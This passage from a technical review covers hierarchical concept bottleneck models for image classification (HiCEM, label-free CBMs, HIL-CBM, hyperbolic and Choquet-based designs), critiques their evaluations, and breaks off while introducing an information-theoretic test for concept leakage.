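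A builder should reconsider the autoencoder's settings before reusing them. Hill and colleagues kept the defaults in Bussmann and colleagues' code, which allow 12,288 features and an average of $k = 32$ active ones. Those defaults come from work on language models, whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a concept vector here has only 16. Even if activations can't be negative, 17 well-chosen directions are enough to rebuild any such vector exactly, so a limit of 32 does little to enforce sparsity. A much smaller $k$ would be a more natural starting point.

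### How a HiCEM combines the sub-concepts

Like a CEM, a HiCEM computes a "present" and an "absent" vector for each parent concept $i$. These are only preliminary. The preliminary "present" vector passes through one small layer for each positive sub-concept $j$, which produces that sub-concept's own vector $\hat{c}_{ij}^+$. A scoring layer shared by all sub-concepts turns this vector into a probability:

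$$\hat{p}_{ij}^+ = \text{sigmoid}(W_s\, \hat{c}_{ij}^+ + b_s)$$

The parent's final "present" vector is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{c}_i^+ = \sum_j \hat{p}_{ij}^+\, \hat{c}_{ij}^+$$

The model also needs a probability for the parent. Because a HiCEM assumes that a parent needs at least one listed child, it uses the highest probability among the children. To keep this step smooth for training, it calculates a soft maximum:

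$$\hat{p}_i^+ = \sum_j \text{softmax}(200\, \hat{p}_i^+ - 100)_j\; \hat{p}_{ij}^+$$

Inside the softmax, $\hat{p}_i^+$ stands for the list of all the children's probabilities. The factor of 200 gives nearly all the weight to the largest probability. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, the result is 0.899, and with a wider gap it is almost exactly the maximum. Subtracting 100 doesn't change the result, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs.

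The negative sub-concepts go through the same steps and give $\hat{p}_i^-$, an estimate of the probability that the parent is absent. The parent's probability is the average of the two estimates:

$$\hat{p}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\hat{p}_i^+ + 1 - \hat{p}_i^-)$$

Suppose the parent is "the first digit is greater than 3". Its most likely positive sub-concept is "the digit is 5", with probability 0.9, and its most likely negative one is "the digit is 3", with probability 0.3. These give two estimates of the parent's probability, 0.9 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the model uses their average, 0.8. As in a CEM, the label predictor then receives the vector $0.8\,\hat{c}_i^+ + 0.2\,\hat{c}_i^-$. It receives one such vector per parent, so sub-concepts can affect the label only through their parent's vector.

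The formula works better for digits than for food, because every digit is exactly one of the listed values, while a dish can contain several ingredients. If a dish has a 50% chance of containing onions and, independently, a 50% chance of containing carrots, the chance that it contains at least one of them is 75%, but the formula gives only 50%, the larger of the two probabilities.

A different problem arises when a dish's only vegetable is one that isn't on the list, such as a leek. During training, the parent's label pushes up the probability of some listed vegetable, while that vegetable's own label pushes it down. Adding a child for "other vegetables" would remove the conflict.

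### What a correction to a sub-concept does

When a person marks a sub-concept as absent, the model sets its probability to 0. When a person marks one as present, the model sets its probability to 1, sets its siblings' probabilities to 0 and marks the parent as present. The label predictor then receives only $\hat{c}_{ij}^+$ for that parent.

The table continues the digit example, with "3" still at 0.3 on the negative side. The model is assumed to recalculate the parent's probability after a sub-concept is marked absent.

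| Correction | "Digit is 4" | "Digit is 5" | "Digit is 6" | "Greater than 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| "5" marked absent | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| "6" marked present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent marked present | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

Ruling out the 5 leaves 6 as the most likely positive sub-concept, at only 0.2, so the probability of the parent concept, "greater than 3", falls below one half even though the person said nothing about it. Marking the right digit as present avoids this side effect.

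Setting the siblings to zero is right for digits but wrong for many dishes, such as the pan of onions and carrots. A person can't correct both values, because marking carrots as present after onions sets onions to zero. Hill and colleagues' kitchen images include such cases, since every risotto has an onion and a random selection of vegetables.

The architecture doesn't require this rule, because the parent's vector is a weighted sum that can include both onions and carrots. A builder can keep the rule for sub-concepts that exclude each other, such as digits, and drop it for those that can occur together.

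The weighted sum can also weaken a correction to the parent. Suppose the model misses the vegetables in a picture and gives each listed one a probability of 0.05. When an expert marks "contains vegetables" as present, the label predictor receives the parent's "present" vector, but every part of that vector is multiplied by 0.05. The correction is therefore weak when the model has missed the concept, which is when someone would want to correct it. Marking a specific vegetable as present works better because its vector gets full weight. Hill and colleagues found that, on average, simulated corrections to parents worked as well in HiCEMs as in CEMs, so this problem may be uncommon in their data.

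### The six datasets

| Dataset | Label to predict | Concepts provided | Sub-concepts to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | Sum of two digits | Whether each digit is greater than 3 | The exact digits |
| SHAPES | Shape, its colour and the background colour | Polygon or not, light or dark colours | The exact shape and colours |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 species | Whether each body part has a light colour and whether it has a dark one (32 concepts in all) | The exact colours |
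| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) | 50 kinds of animal | Four broad concepts, such as "patterned", and many ordinary ones | Children of the four, such as spots and stripes |
| PseudoKitchens | 10 recipes | Fruit, vegetables, pasta and ungrouped ingredients | Individual fruits, vegetables and pastas |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes | 55 broad categories, such as plant, tool and vehicle | No labels available |

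For this work, Hill and colleagues created PseudoKitchens, a dataset of 12,000 realistic kitchen images rendered with 3D graphics software. For each image, a program chooses one of five kitchens and one of ten recipes, places the ingredients on the worktops or tables, and varies the lighting and the camera position.

Because the program places every object, the ingredient labels contain no human error. The dataset also records which pixels belong to each ingredient, which shows whether an ingredient is hidden or out of shot. The *Dataset Card for PseudoKitchens* lists recognising recipes and locating concepts in an image among the dataset's uses.

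PseudoKitchens is also a better test of corrections than CUB because its concepts vary between images with the same class label. For example, one smoothie can contain bananas and another pears. In CUB, AwA2 and ImageNet, all images in a class have the same concept labels. A CEM that identifies 98% of the animals in AwA2 correctly could therefore predict "stripes" from the type of animal, without detecting any stripes.

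### Accuracy and the effect of corrections

For the first five datasets, Hill and colleagues withheld the finer labels during the first round of training and later used them to evaluate the sub-concepts. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The control in the table is a HiCEM with the same architecture but no sub-concept labels.

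| Dataset | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, HiCEM | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, control | Label accuracy, original CEM | Label accuracy, CEM with sub-concepts | Label accuracy, HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| SHAPES | 0.93 | 0.88 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| AwA2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 | 66% | 66% | 65% |
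| ImageNet | – | – | 79% | – | 78% |

The sub-concept scores of 0.85 to 0.93 look less impressive given that the control scored 0.73 to 0.88. The labels from Concept Splitting added 0.15 on AwA2 and 0.13 on PseudoKitchens, but only 0.04 on birds. They did better than label-free CBMs, which get their concepts from a language model and scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the three datasets where they worked.

Hill and colleagues stress that a HiCEM's label accuracy is never more than 2 points below the original CEM's. But a builder could add the discovered sub-concepts to an ordinary CEM as a flat list. On birds, this flat CEM reached 79%, compared with 74% for the HiCEM. The sub-concept labels improved the flat model but lowered the HiCEM's accuracy, which was 77% without them.

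The likely reason is that a flat CEM gives the label predictor a separate vector for each colour, while a HiCEM has to fit all of a body part's colours into its parents' vectors. On the other datasets, the two designs were within about a point of each other.

The simulated corrections to sub-concepts took their values from the withheld labels. They usually raised label accuracy, but some had no effect and some lowered it very slightly. In the control model, corrections could reduce accuracy, so training on the discovered labels makes the sub-concepts more useful to correct. On birds and PseudoKitchens, corrections raised accuracy more in the HiCEM than in the flat CEM. This larger gain is the best evidence for the hierarchical design, but on birds the HiCEM started 5 points lower and had more room to improve.

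### How the withheld labels helped

In these five experiments, Hill and colleagues also used the withheld labels to choose which sub-concepts to keep, even though Concept Splitting is meant to reduce the need for annotation. For each withheld concept, they found the feature whose labels matched it best and kept it if the match had a ROC-AUC above 0.7. They left all other features out of the evaluation and the HiCEM's training.

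The averages in the table therefore cover only the sub-concepts that resembled something already on a list. They leave out any withheld concept that no feature matched, and they don't show what share of all the discovered features a person would find meaningful.

Without those labels, someone has to make the selection by hand. Splitting 32 bird concepts means training 64 autoencoders, which produce up to 786,432 features from fewer than 6,000 training photographs. Many of these features will never be active or will duplicate others, but the rest could still be far too many to inspect.

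A practical compromise is to label a few hundred images with the sub-concepts users need, then keep the autoencoder features that best match those labels. A builder who does this should also train a simple classifier directly on the same labels, which Hill and colleagues don't include among their baselines. If the classifier does as well, the autoencoders aren't worth the extra work.

### What people thought of the sub-concepts

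ImageNet has no withheld labels, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the sub-concepts instead. Most were students, colleagues, friends or relatives of the researchers. They answered two types of question: whether a named sub-concept was an example of its parent, and whether an image showed the sub-concept that Concept Splitting had labelled it with. For comparison, some questions used a random word or image. Each person answered up to 100 questions, and the analysis left out their first five answers of each type.

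| What people judged | Yes | "They are the same" | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a sub-concept | 60.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Random word | 3.8% | 0.2% | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| Image with the sub-concept's label | 54.8% | – | 38.7% | 6.5% |
| Random image | 0.9% | – | 97.9% | 1.2% |

Hill and colleagues report that sub-concept names fitted the parent concept in 67.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for random words. The 67.9% includes answers of "they are the same". Excluding those answers gives 60.6%, which is the fairer figure because a sub-concept with the same meaning as its parent doesn't split it.

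The differences from the random words and images are far too large to be chance, but these baselines are easy to beat. For example, if the parent is "vehicle" and the sub-concept is "ships", a method that had only found vehicles in general would still do better than random ImageNet photographs, which rarely show any vehicle. Random photographs of vehicles would have been a more informative comparison.

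The 38.7% of "no" answers about images have two possible causes. The feature may have grouped unrelated images, or the automatic procedure may have given a sensible group a bad name. A builder can tell which applies by showing people a set of images for each feature and asking them to name what the images have in common. If they can't agree on a name, the sub-concept is unsuitable for corrections.

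### When the discovered label means more than its name

An earlier version of the method, presented in *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024), grouped a CEM's vectors with a standard clustering algorithm and retrained the whole model after each new concept. Finding ten concepts this way took an average of 14 hours on a task with only ten kinds of animal. Simulated corrections to the new concepts improved accuracy only slightly at best and sometimes reduced it.

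On the digit task, one discovered concept matched "the second digit is 1", but few of the images with that label had 0 as their first digit. The label also depended on the first digit, probably because the CEM's vectors were trained to help predict the sum. The model therefore learned roughly "the second digit is 1 and the first isn't 0", while the correction stated only whether the second digit was 1. This mismatch comes from the same leakage that makes the discovery possible.

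Concept Splitting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it still trains on the discovered labels and uses the dataset's labels for corrections. A builder can check for the problem by comparing how often every other known concept occurs in images with the discovered label and in images that truly have the named property. For the concept above, the share of images with 0 as the first digit would have been clearly too low among those with the discovered label.

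Hill and colleagues also tried clustering again, using combined vectors from two CEMs built on different image networks. Clustering puts each image in only one group, so the sub-concepts are mutually exclusive, as the HiCEM's correction rule assumes. On birds, the clusters reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the autoencoders, although the matching procedure was somewhat different. On PseudoKitchens, where ingredients occur together, the clusters reached 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the autoencoders. Clustering is worth trying for attributes such as colour or shape, but it takes more computation.

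### Adding a third level

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the method to sub-concepts of sub-concepts, such as red apples under apples under fruit. Its autoencoder has 4,096 main features, each with up to 512 finer ones that can be active only when the main feature is. The new model, Deep-HiCEM, changes two of the formulas above. It calculates the parent's probability directly from the preliminary vectors, so a dish with an unlisted vegetable no longer causes a conflict. It also joins the sub-concepts' vectors end to end and compresses them with a learned layer, instead of adding them up as the HiCEM did.

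The test used a new version of PseudoKitchens with several varieties of apple, potato and pepper. The ROC-AUC was 0.80 for the ingredients and 0.79 for the varieties, again counting only those that matched a withheld concept. Label accuracy was 58%, about the same as the HiCEM's 57%. But correcting some of the discovered concepts reduced accuracy, most clearly on this dataset. The paper suggests that inaccurate or biased discovered labels may be the cause, but does not settle the question.

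Independent tests also give reason for caution about deeper levels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image vectors, without any labelled concepts. Most learned hierarchies of only two levels. A common fault was absorption, in which a specific feature suppresses the general one, so that a picture of a tennis racket activates "tennis racket" but activates "tennis" only weakly or not at all. Concept Splitting avoids this between a labelled parent and its children, because the parent's labels don't come from the autoencoder.

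One of the six designs has a built-in hierarchy and inspired the autoencoder in *Digging Deeper*. In Grandien and colleagues' tests, its features were about as coherent as random ones, and its child features were generally no more specific than their parents. Starting from a labelled concept may make the task easier, and the score of 0.79 for varieties suggests it sometimes does.

The image network can also produce unwanted groupings. Hill and colleagues use CLIP in all their main models. A different autoencoder applied to CLIP grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under one "pool" feature, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. Someone checking the feature would notice this immediately from its images, but not from its name alone.

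## Building a hierarchy with language and vision models

Concept Splitting still needs people to label the parent concepts. A label-free CBM replaces these people with a language model and a vision-language model such as CLIP. Several recent designs add a hierarchy to label-free CBMs. A builder needs to know whether the hierarchy improves accuracy, shortens the explanations or helps people understand them, because a design can do one without the others.

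### How a label-free CBM gets and scores its concepts

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced the method in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) and built the first CBM for ImageNet. They asked GPT-3 three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people usually see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For a tench, the sample answers in the prompts include "a pond" as its surroundings and "vertebrate" as its category. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), earlier methods took their concepts from knowledge graphs.

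Filters then shorten the list. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) reuses the procedure and gives its thresholds. It removes long phrases, concepts whose text vectors have cosine similarity above 0.85 with a class name, and concepts with similarity above 0.9 to another concept. Without the class-name filter, a model could explain "goldfish" with "a golden fish".

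Next, the builder adds a linear layer to an ordinary image network, with one unit per concept. Over the whole training set, unit $i$ produces a list of activations $q_i$, and CLIP produces a list $P_i$ of similarities between the same images and the concept's name. Training maximises the agreement between the two lists, which *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* defines as

$$\text{sim}(q_i, P_i) = \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_i^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_i^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{P}_i^{\,3} \rVert}$$

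The bars mean that each list is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to every entry. An image on which both values are three standard deviations above average counts 729 times as much as one on which both are one above, compared with nine times as much without the cube. The unit therefore learns mainly from the images that CLIP scores highest.

This comparison comes from CLIP-Dissect, a tool for naming the units of a trained network. According to *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), CLIP-Dissect compares each unit's activations with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts and picks the closest match. A label-free CBM does the reverse, fixing the name first and then training the unit to match it.

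Finally, a sparse linear label predictor limits how many concepts each class depends on. On ImageNet, the label-free CBM reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network.

Some designs skip the trained layer and use CLIP's scores directly. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang et al., 2023) presents LaBo, which does this with concepts generated by GPT-3 and a selection rule that favours distinctive and varied ones. Across 11 datasets, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than a linear classifier on image features when each class had a single training image, and about as accurate with more images.

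Label-free concepts are harder to correct than labelled ones. Their values are scores, with no fixed score that means "present", and the dataset usually has no concept labels for simulating interventions. CLIP's mistakes also pass into the concepts. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found in *CHOQOLATE* that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" activates even on close-ups of a cat's face. Marking the tail as absent would be correct for such a photograph, but could remove evidence that the model was using to recognise the cat.

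### From the whole image to its patches

The same problem motivated the coarse-to-fine CBM of 2024. A model that scores whole images can detect an elephant and then activate the concept "tusks" when no tusks are visible. Panousis and colleagues therefore score general concepts on the whole image and detailed ones on 16 separate patches, each enlarged to CLIP's input size.

Every concept has an on-off switch, and a linear layer predicts the probability that the switch is on from the image or patch vector. A detailed concept counts only if both its own switch and the switch of a general concept it belongs to are on. The loss is the sum of the label losses at the two levels and a penalty that pushes the switches towards off. At inference, a switch is on if its probability is above 5%.

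Linking the levels raised the patch level's accuracy from 59.6% to 73.2% on birds and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet. But the general concepts are the class names, so the link gives the patch level an initial prediction of the class. At the whole-image level, accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than that of a flat model with the same CLIP network on both datasets, and on the scene dataset, SUN, it was about half a point lower. The larger gains over the original label-free CBM are partly due to a different image network.

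Panousis and colleagues also compared the active concepts with CUB's per-photograph labels. Of the concepts that were active or labelled as present, 17.6% were both, compared with 9.5% for a flat model. This is an improvement, but most of the explanation still doesn't match what annotators saw. The explanations are also very long. On ImageNet, an average of 15% of the detailed concepts were active, or about 3,000 if the pool has 20 for each of the 1,000 classes.

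Two newer designs place the hierarchy's levels differently. *CFM* (2026) learns concepts on local image regions and extracts hierarchical relations between them, for use in tasks beyond classification. *Hierarchical Concept Bottleneck With Compensation Concept Learning* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a concept layer to each layer of the image network, with concepts of a matching level of detail. Each concept layer also learns "compensation concepts" to fill gaps in the predefined list. With one CLIP network, the model was more accurate than the version without concepts. Compensation concepts may act as a side channel, so it is worth measuring accuracy with and without them.

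### Two levels of concepts and classes

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, organise the classes as well as the concepts. Their HIL-CBM predicts a general class such as "dog" and a specific one such as "border collie", each from its own set of concepts. They used GPT-4 to sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 groups and CUB's 200 species into 70. They used the existing 20 groups in CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 kinds of object.

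Two losses link the general and specific concept layers, but the model doesn't record which specific concept belongs under which general one. The first loss penalises differences between the two layers' saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a layer's output. Each map is computed from the sum of all the concepts in its layer, so the loss can make both layers respond to the dog instead of the background, but it can't match "fur" with "black and white fur".

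The second loss acts on the classes. It joins the scores for all specific and general classes into one list, applies a softmax to get $\hat{Y}$, and compares this with a target $Y$ that marks the two correct classes. The full loss for the label predictors is

$$L = L_{\text{general}} + L_{\text{specific}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(Y \,\|\, \hat{Y})$$

The last term rewards the correct pair of classes but doesn't compare the two predictions, so they can still conflict. They conflicted on 10% of bird photographs and 16% of ImageNet images, compared with 12% and 19% without this loss.

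The table shows accuracy on the specific classes. Places365 is a dataset of 365 kinds of scene.

| Dataset | Flat label-free CBM | HIL-CBM without the two losses | Full HIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 74.3% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Places365 | 43.7% | 45.4% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to the hierarchy, because giving the flat model as many concepts as HIL-CBM barely helped. But the second loss comes with an extra round of training, which refits the remaining weights without the sparsity penalty. On ImageNet, adding only this loss and its extra round raised accuracy from 72.0% to 74.9%. The flat model was not refitted, so some of the gain may come from refitting. Refitting the flat model in the same way would show whether it does.

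The general level is also less reliable than it looks. On ImageNet, it chose the right group 81.5% of the time, while the specific prediction fell in the right group 87.8% of the time. A builder who only wants the group can get it more accurately by looking up which group the predicted specific class belongs to. Automatically restricting the specific prediction to the group predicted at the general level would often rule out the right answer.

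### One photograph at two levels

An invented example shows how the two explanations fit together. The photograph shows a border collie on a leash, and concept values are in standard deviations above the average. At the general level, "fur" has a value of 1.5, "leash" 0.3 and "round ears" 0.6:

- dog = fur + 2 × leash
- bear = fur + 2 × round ears

At the specific level, "black and white fur" has a value of 2.0, "sheep nearby" 0.2, "black eye patches" 0.5 and "golden fur" −1.0:

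- border collie = black and white fur + sheep nearby
- giant panda = black and white fur + black eye patches
- golden retriever = golden fur

| Step | General class | Specific class |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | Bear, 65% | Giant panda, 56% |
| "Leash" raised to 2 | Dog, 94% | Giant panda, 56% |
| Specific classes limited to dogs | Dog, 94% | Border collie, 96% |

The user first sees that the model predicts a bear because of the fur and round ears, then a panda because of the black and white fur and eye patches. The leash is plainly visible, so she corrects its value. This fixes the general class but leaves the specific one unchanged, because the two levels share no concept values. She also has to rule out every class that isn't a dog.

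Xie and colleagues demonstrate this last step on a single ImageNet image. In another example, the concept "a bell" makes the model predict a church instead of a bell tower. An expert fixes the error by changing the model's weights, which affects every future image, whereas a concept intervention affects only one. The researchers didn't measure how often either kind of fix works.

Fifty paid raters scored explanations from HIL-CBM and the flat label-free CBM on a scale from 1 to 5, using 35 random ImageNet images. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for how well its explanations helped raters understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for the flat model. The averages for the accuracy of the explanations were 3.38 and 2.84. About half of HIL-CBM's ratings for understanding were 4 or 5, compared with a third for the flat model.

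The raters gave opinions about explanations and didn't have to predict an output or correct a concept. People can feel they understand a model without being able to predict its errors. HIL-CBM also showed the raters an extra prediction, the group name (such as "dog"), which alone may have made its explanations easier to follow. A flat model that also displays the group name would be a fairer comparison.

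### A decision tree built from images

Wang and Paschke build the tree for their Concept Flow Model from the images. They average the CLIP vectors of each class, repeatedly merge the closest classes or groups, and remove forks that separate their groups poorly. A language model then names the groups. The choice of tree matters most for classes that look alike. Grouping classes at random lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 60.4% on birds, but only from 92.3% to 90.8% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

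Each fork starts with the concepts that a language model listed for the classes below it. A classifier with a penalty on its weights ranks these concepts by how well they separate the classes, and the fork keeps the best. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 83.8% when the concepts most similar to the images were chosen instead, because many of them were redundant.

Training minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the path to the correct class. Adding a separate loss for each fork lowered accuracy slightly.

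The tree's main benefit is sparsity. On ImageNet it matched LaBo's accuracy of 72.9% with an average of 339 concepts per class instead of 868. When Wang and Paschke limited both the tree and a flat post-hoc CBM to about five concepts per class on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 90.7% accuracy and the flat model 85.9%.

A short path can still give a poor explanation. For a photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, the first fork chose the right branch with 99% probability, but its top concepts included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". The second probably appeared because of the word "clean". The last fork used sensible concepts, such as visible weight plates.

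The path helps locate uncertainty. When the model mistook a parking meter for a reel, it split its probability 69% to 31% at the second fork but was almost certain at the forks before and after it. A person would know to check the second fork, but its top concepts included "tactical utility belt" and "graduated fluid chamber", which give them little to correct. Wang and Paschke did not test corrections or whether people understand the paths.

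### A hierarchy encoded in geometry

Hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from its centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Uyterlinde and colleagues use this property through HyCoCLIP, an existing vision-language model that places general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards. "Dog" should lie inside the cone of "animal", and photographs of dogs should lie inside both cones. The researchers take this hierarchy from the pretrained model and train only the label predictor.

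A cone's half-angle $\omega$ depends on the length of the concept's vector $v$:

$$\omega = \arcsin\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

With the paper's settings ($K = 0.04$ and $\kappa = 0.1$), a vector of length 0.27 gives a half-angle of about 70°, and one of length 0.5 gives about 30°. Uyterlinde and colleagues discard concepts shorter than 0.27, because their cones include almost everything. If $\phi$ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, the concept's value is

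$$a = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi}{\omega}\right)$$

For a cone with a half-angle of 30° and $\eta = 1.2$, an image at 24° gets a value of 0.4 and an image at 40° gets 0. Many concepts therefore have a value of exactly 0. Because $\eta$ is above 1, images slightly outside the cone still get a positive value.

A child concept can be active when its parent is not, although the paper describes these values as hierarchically consistent by construction. In its measurements on scenes with $\eta = 1.5$, the parent was active for 84% of active child concepts, compared with 63% in a flat model. With $\eta = 1.2$, these figures fell to 17% and 8%. A builder who needs "dog" to imply "animal" has to enforce that rule separately.

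The next table shows ImageNet accuracy for different limits on the number of concepts. The first two models use HyCoCLIP, trained on 20 million image-text pairs, and the third uses the original CLIP, trained on 400 million.

| Concepts allowed | Flat, HyCoCLIP | Hyperbolic, HyCoCLIP | Flat, original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5% | 34.6% | 34.0% |
| 20 | 26.0% | 44.2% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 46.2% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
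| Best result at any number | 57.9% | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The geometry helps a lot when explanations must be short, but hardly at all when their length isn't limited. With 20 concepts, the better-trained CLIP matters more than the hierarchy.

The cones also determine how corrections spread. When a user suppresses "animal", the model also suppresses every concept inside the cone for "animal", such as "dog". For these corrections, the cone's width depends on the length of the parent concept's vector, using a rule fitted to 10,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database of word relations. Only suppression spreads this way, so marking "dog" as present doesn't activate "animal".

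Uyterlinde and colleagues tested this with simulated corrections. For each misclassified image, they chose a concept that contributed strongly to the wrong answer but was absent from the image, and gradually lowered its value. The hyperbolic model switched to the correct class on 19% more images than a flat label-free model with equally sparse concepts did.

This test used only misclassified images, so it could not show whether corrections turn right predictions into wrong ones. That omission matters more when corrections spread, because suppressing a parent concept also removes the value of any concept wrongly placed in its cone. Running the same procedure on correctly classified images would show how often corrections introduce errors.

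The 19% also doesn't measure the effect of spreading the corrections, since the two models calculate their concept values differently. Uyterlinde and colleagues added parent-child links from WordNet to the flat model but saw no benefit. Only 101 of the 613 CIFAR-100 concepts were in WordNet, and none of the concepts that contributed most had child concepts there.

### Groups that form during training

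In CHOQOLATE, the model learns the groups itself. Kazmierczak and colleagues start from concept lists that people chose, such as 39 concepts for telling cats, dogs and cars apart. CLIP scores the concepts, and the model combines them into eight nodes before predicting the class. Each node calculates a Choquet integral, a weighted average that can also take pairs of concepts into account:

$$C(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} \big[ b_{jl} \min(u_j, u_l) + c_{jl} \max(u_j, u_l) \big]$$

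Here $u_j$ is the score of concept $j$, from 0 to 1, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, while the maximum is high if either is.

Suppose a node gives a weight of 0.4 to "ear", 0.4 to the minimum of "ear" and "muzzle", and 0.2 to their maximum. If "ear" scores 0.9 and "muzzle" 0.8, the node's value is 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.86. Correcting "ear" to 0 lowers the node's value to 0.16, because the minimum also falls to 0.

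The training loss is the usual label loss plus a penalty on the pair weights. The loss doesn't specify the groups, which form because the update to each weight is proportional to its current size. A concept that gains weight early therefore tends to keep it, and a weight near zero hardly changes. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, "train" dominated one node first. Related concepts then gained weight, and the weights of unrelated ones fell to zero.

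When every method used eight nodes, CHOQOLATE reached 64.2% on COCO, and the next best method reached 56.9%. On cats, dogs and cars, a flat post-hoc CBM did better than CHOQOLATE, with 96.7% to its 95.1%. On the 200 bird species, CHOQOLATE reached only 34.2%, so eight nodes are far too few for a task of that size.

Its nodes depend on far fewer concepts than those of the other methods, but the concepts in a node aren't always more closely related. On COCO, their average correlation was 0.409, compared with 0.408 for the post-hoc CBM. The groups reflect only how CLIP's scores vary together, so a correction to "ear" shouldn't overwrite "muzzle" just because they share a node.

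Because no weight is negative, marking a concept as absent can only lower a node's value, so the model can't, for example, use the absence of ears as direct evidence for a car. The model also needs a weight for every pair of concepts, or about 51,000 weights for the 226 bird concepts and 100 million for a list of 10,000.

Kazmierczak and colleagues removed misleading concepts from the whole model, but didn't test corrections to single images. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so models learn to rely on the background. Setting the weights of the known background concepts to zero raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 46.5% to 68.3%, although results varied by about 10 points between runs. This method needs no retraining and is useful when an expert knows which concepts are misleading.

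### Accuracy, sparsity and human understanding

| Design | Accuracy compared with flat models | Sparser explanations | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine CBM | Within about a point at the whole-image level | No | None |
| HIL-CBM | 1 to 4 points higher, perhaps partly from extra training | Not shown | 50 raters preferred its explanations |
| Concept Flow Model | About the same | Yes, though often still over 100 concepts | None |
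| Hyperbolic CBM | Much higher with few concepts, similar on ImageNet without a limit | Yes | None |
| CHOQOLATE | Higher on two of four datasets, with eight nodes | Yes, within each node | None |

The only direct evidence about people is the ratings for HIL-CBM. The sparsity results show that a person would have less to read, but a short list can still be wrong, as in the weightlifting example. The tree and the hyperbolic model are the best candidates for a builder who wants short explanations. HIL-CBM is a better fit if users think in terms of general and specific classes.

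The baseline should be a flat model with the same image network, number of concepts and training stages. A stronger test with people would show them the explanation without the model's answer and ask them to predict that answer. It would include images the model gets wrong as well as ones it gets right.

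## Testing a model for concept leakage

A short list of sensible concepts explains a prediction only if the concept values carry no information beyond the concepts' meaning. Concept accuracy can't show whether this is true. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with concept weights $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 0.01. Both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the label. When the researchers set all the concepts to their true values, the first model stayed at 100% and the second fell to about 33%. Since the models had already identified every concept correctly, the corrections only changed values such as 0.8 to 1, so the second model must have been relying on the exact decimals.

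All the results below come from dataset labels and simulated interventions. No people took part.

### Leakage in bits

Entropy, written $H(Y)$, measures how uncertain the label is. With four equally likely classes it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the class. Mutual information is the drop in entropy once the concept is known:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

A useful concept should be informative about the label, so a predicted concept $\hat{C}$ leaks label information only when its mutual information with the label $Y$ exceeds that of the true concept $C$, or $I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$. Similarly, the prediction for concept $i$ leaks information about concept $j$ when $I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$.

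Suppose a model has to tell apart crows, ravens, swans and white doves, all equally common, and its only concept is "black wings".

| Species | True value | Predicted value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Swan | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dove | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

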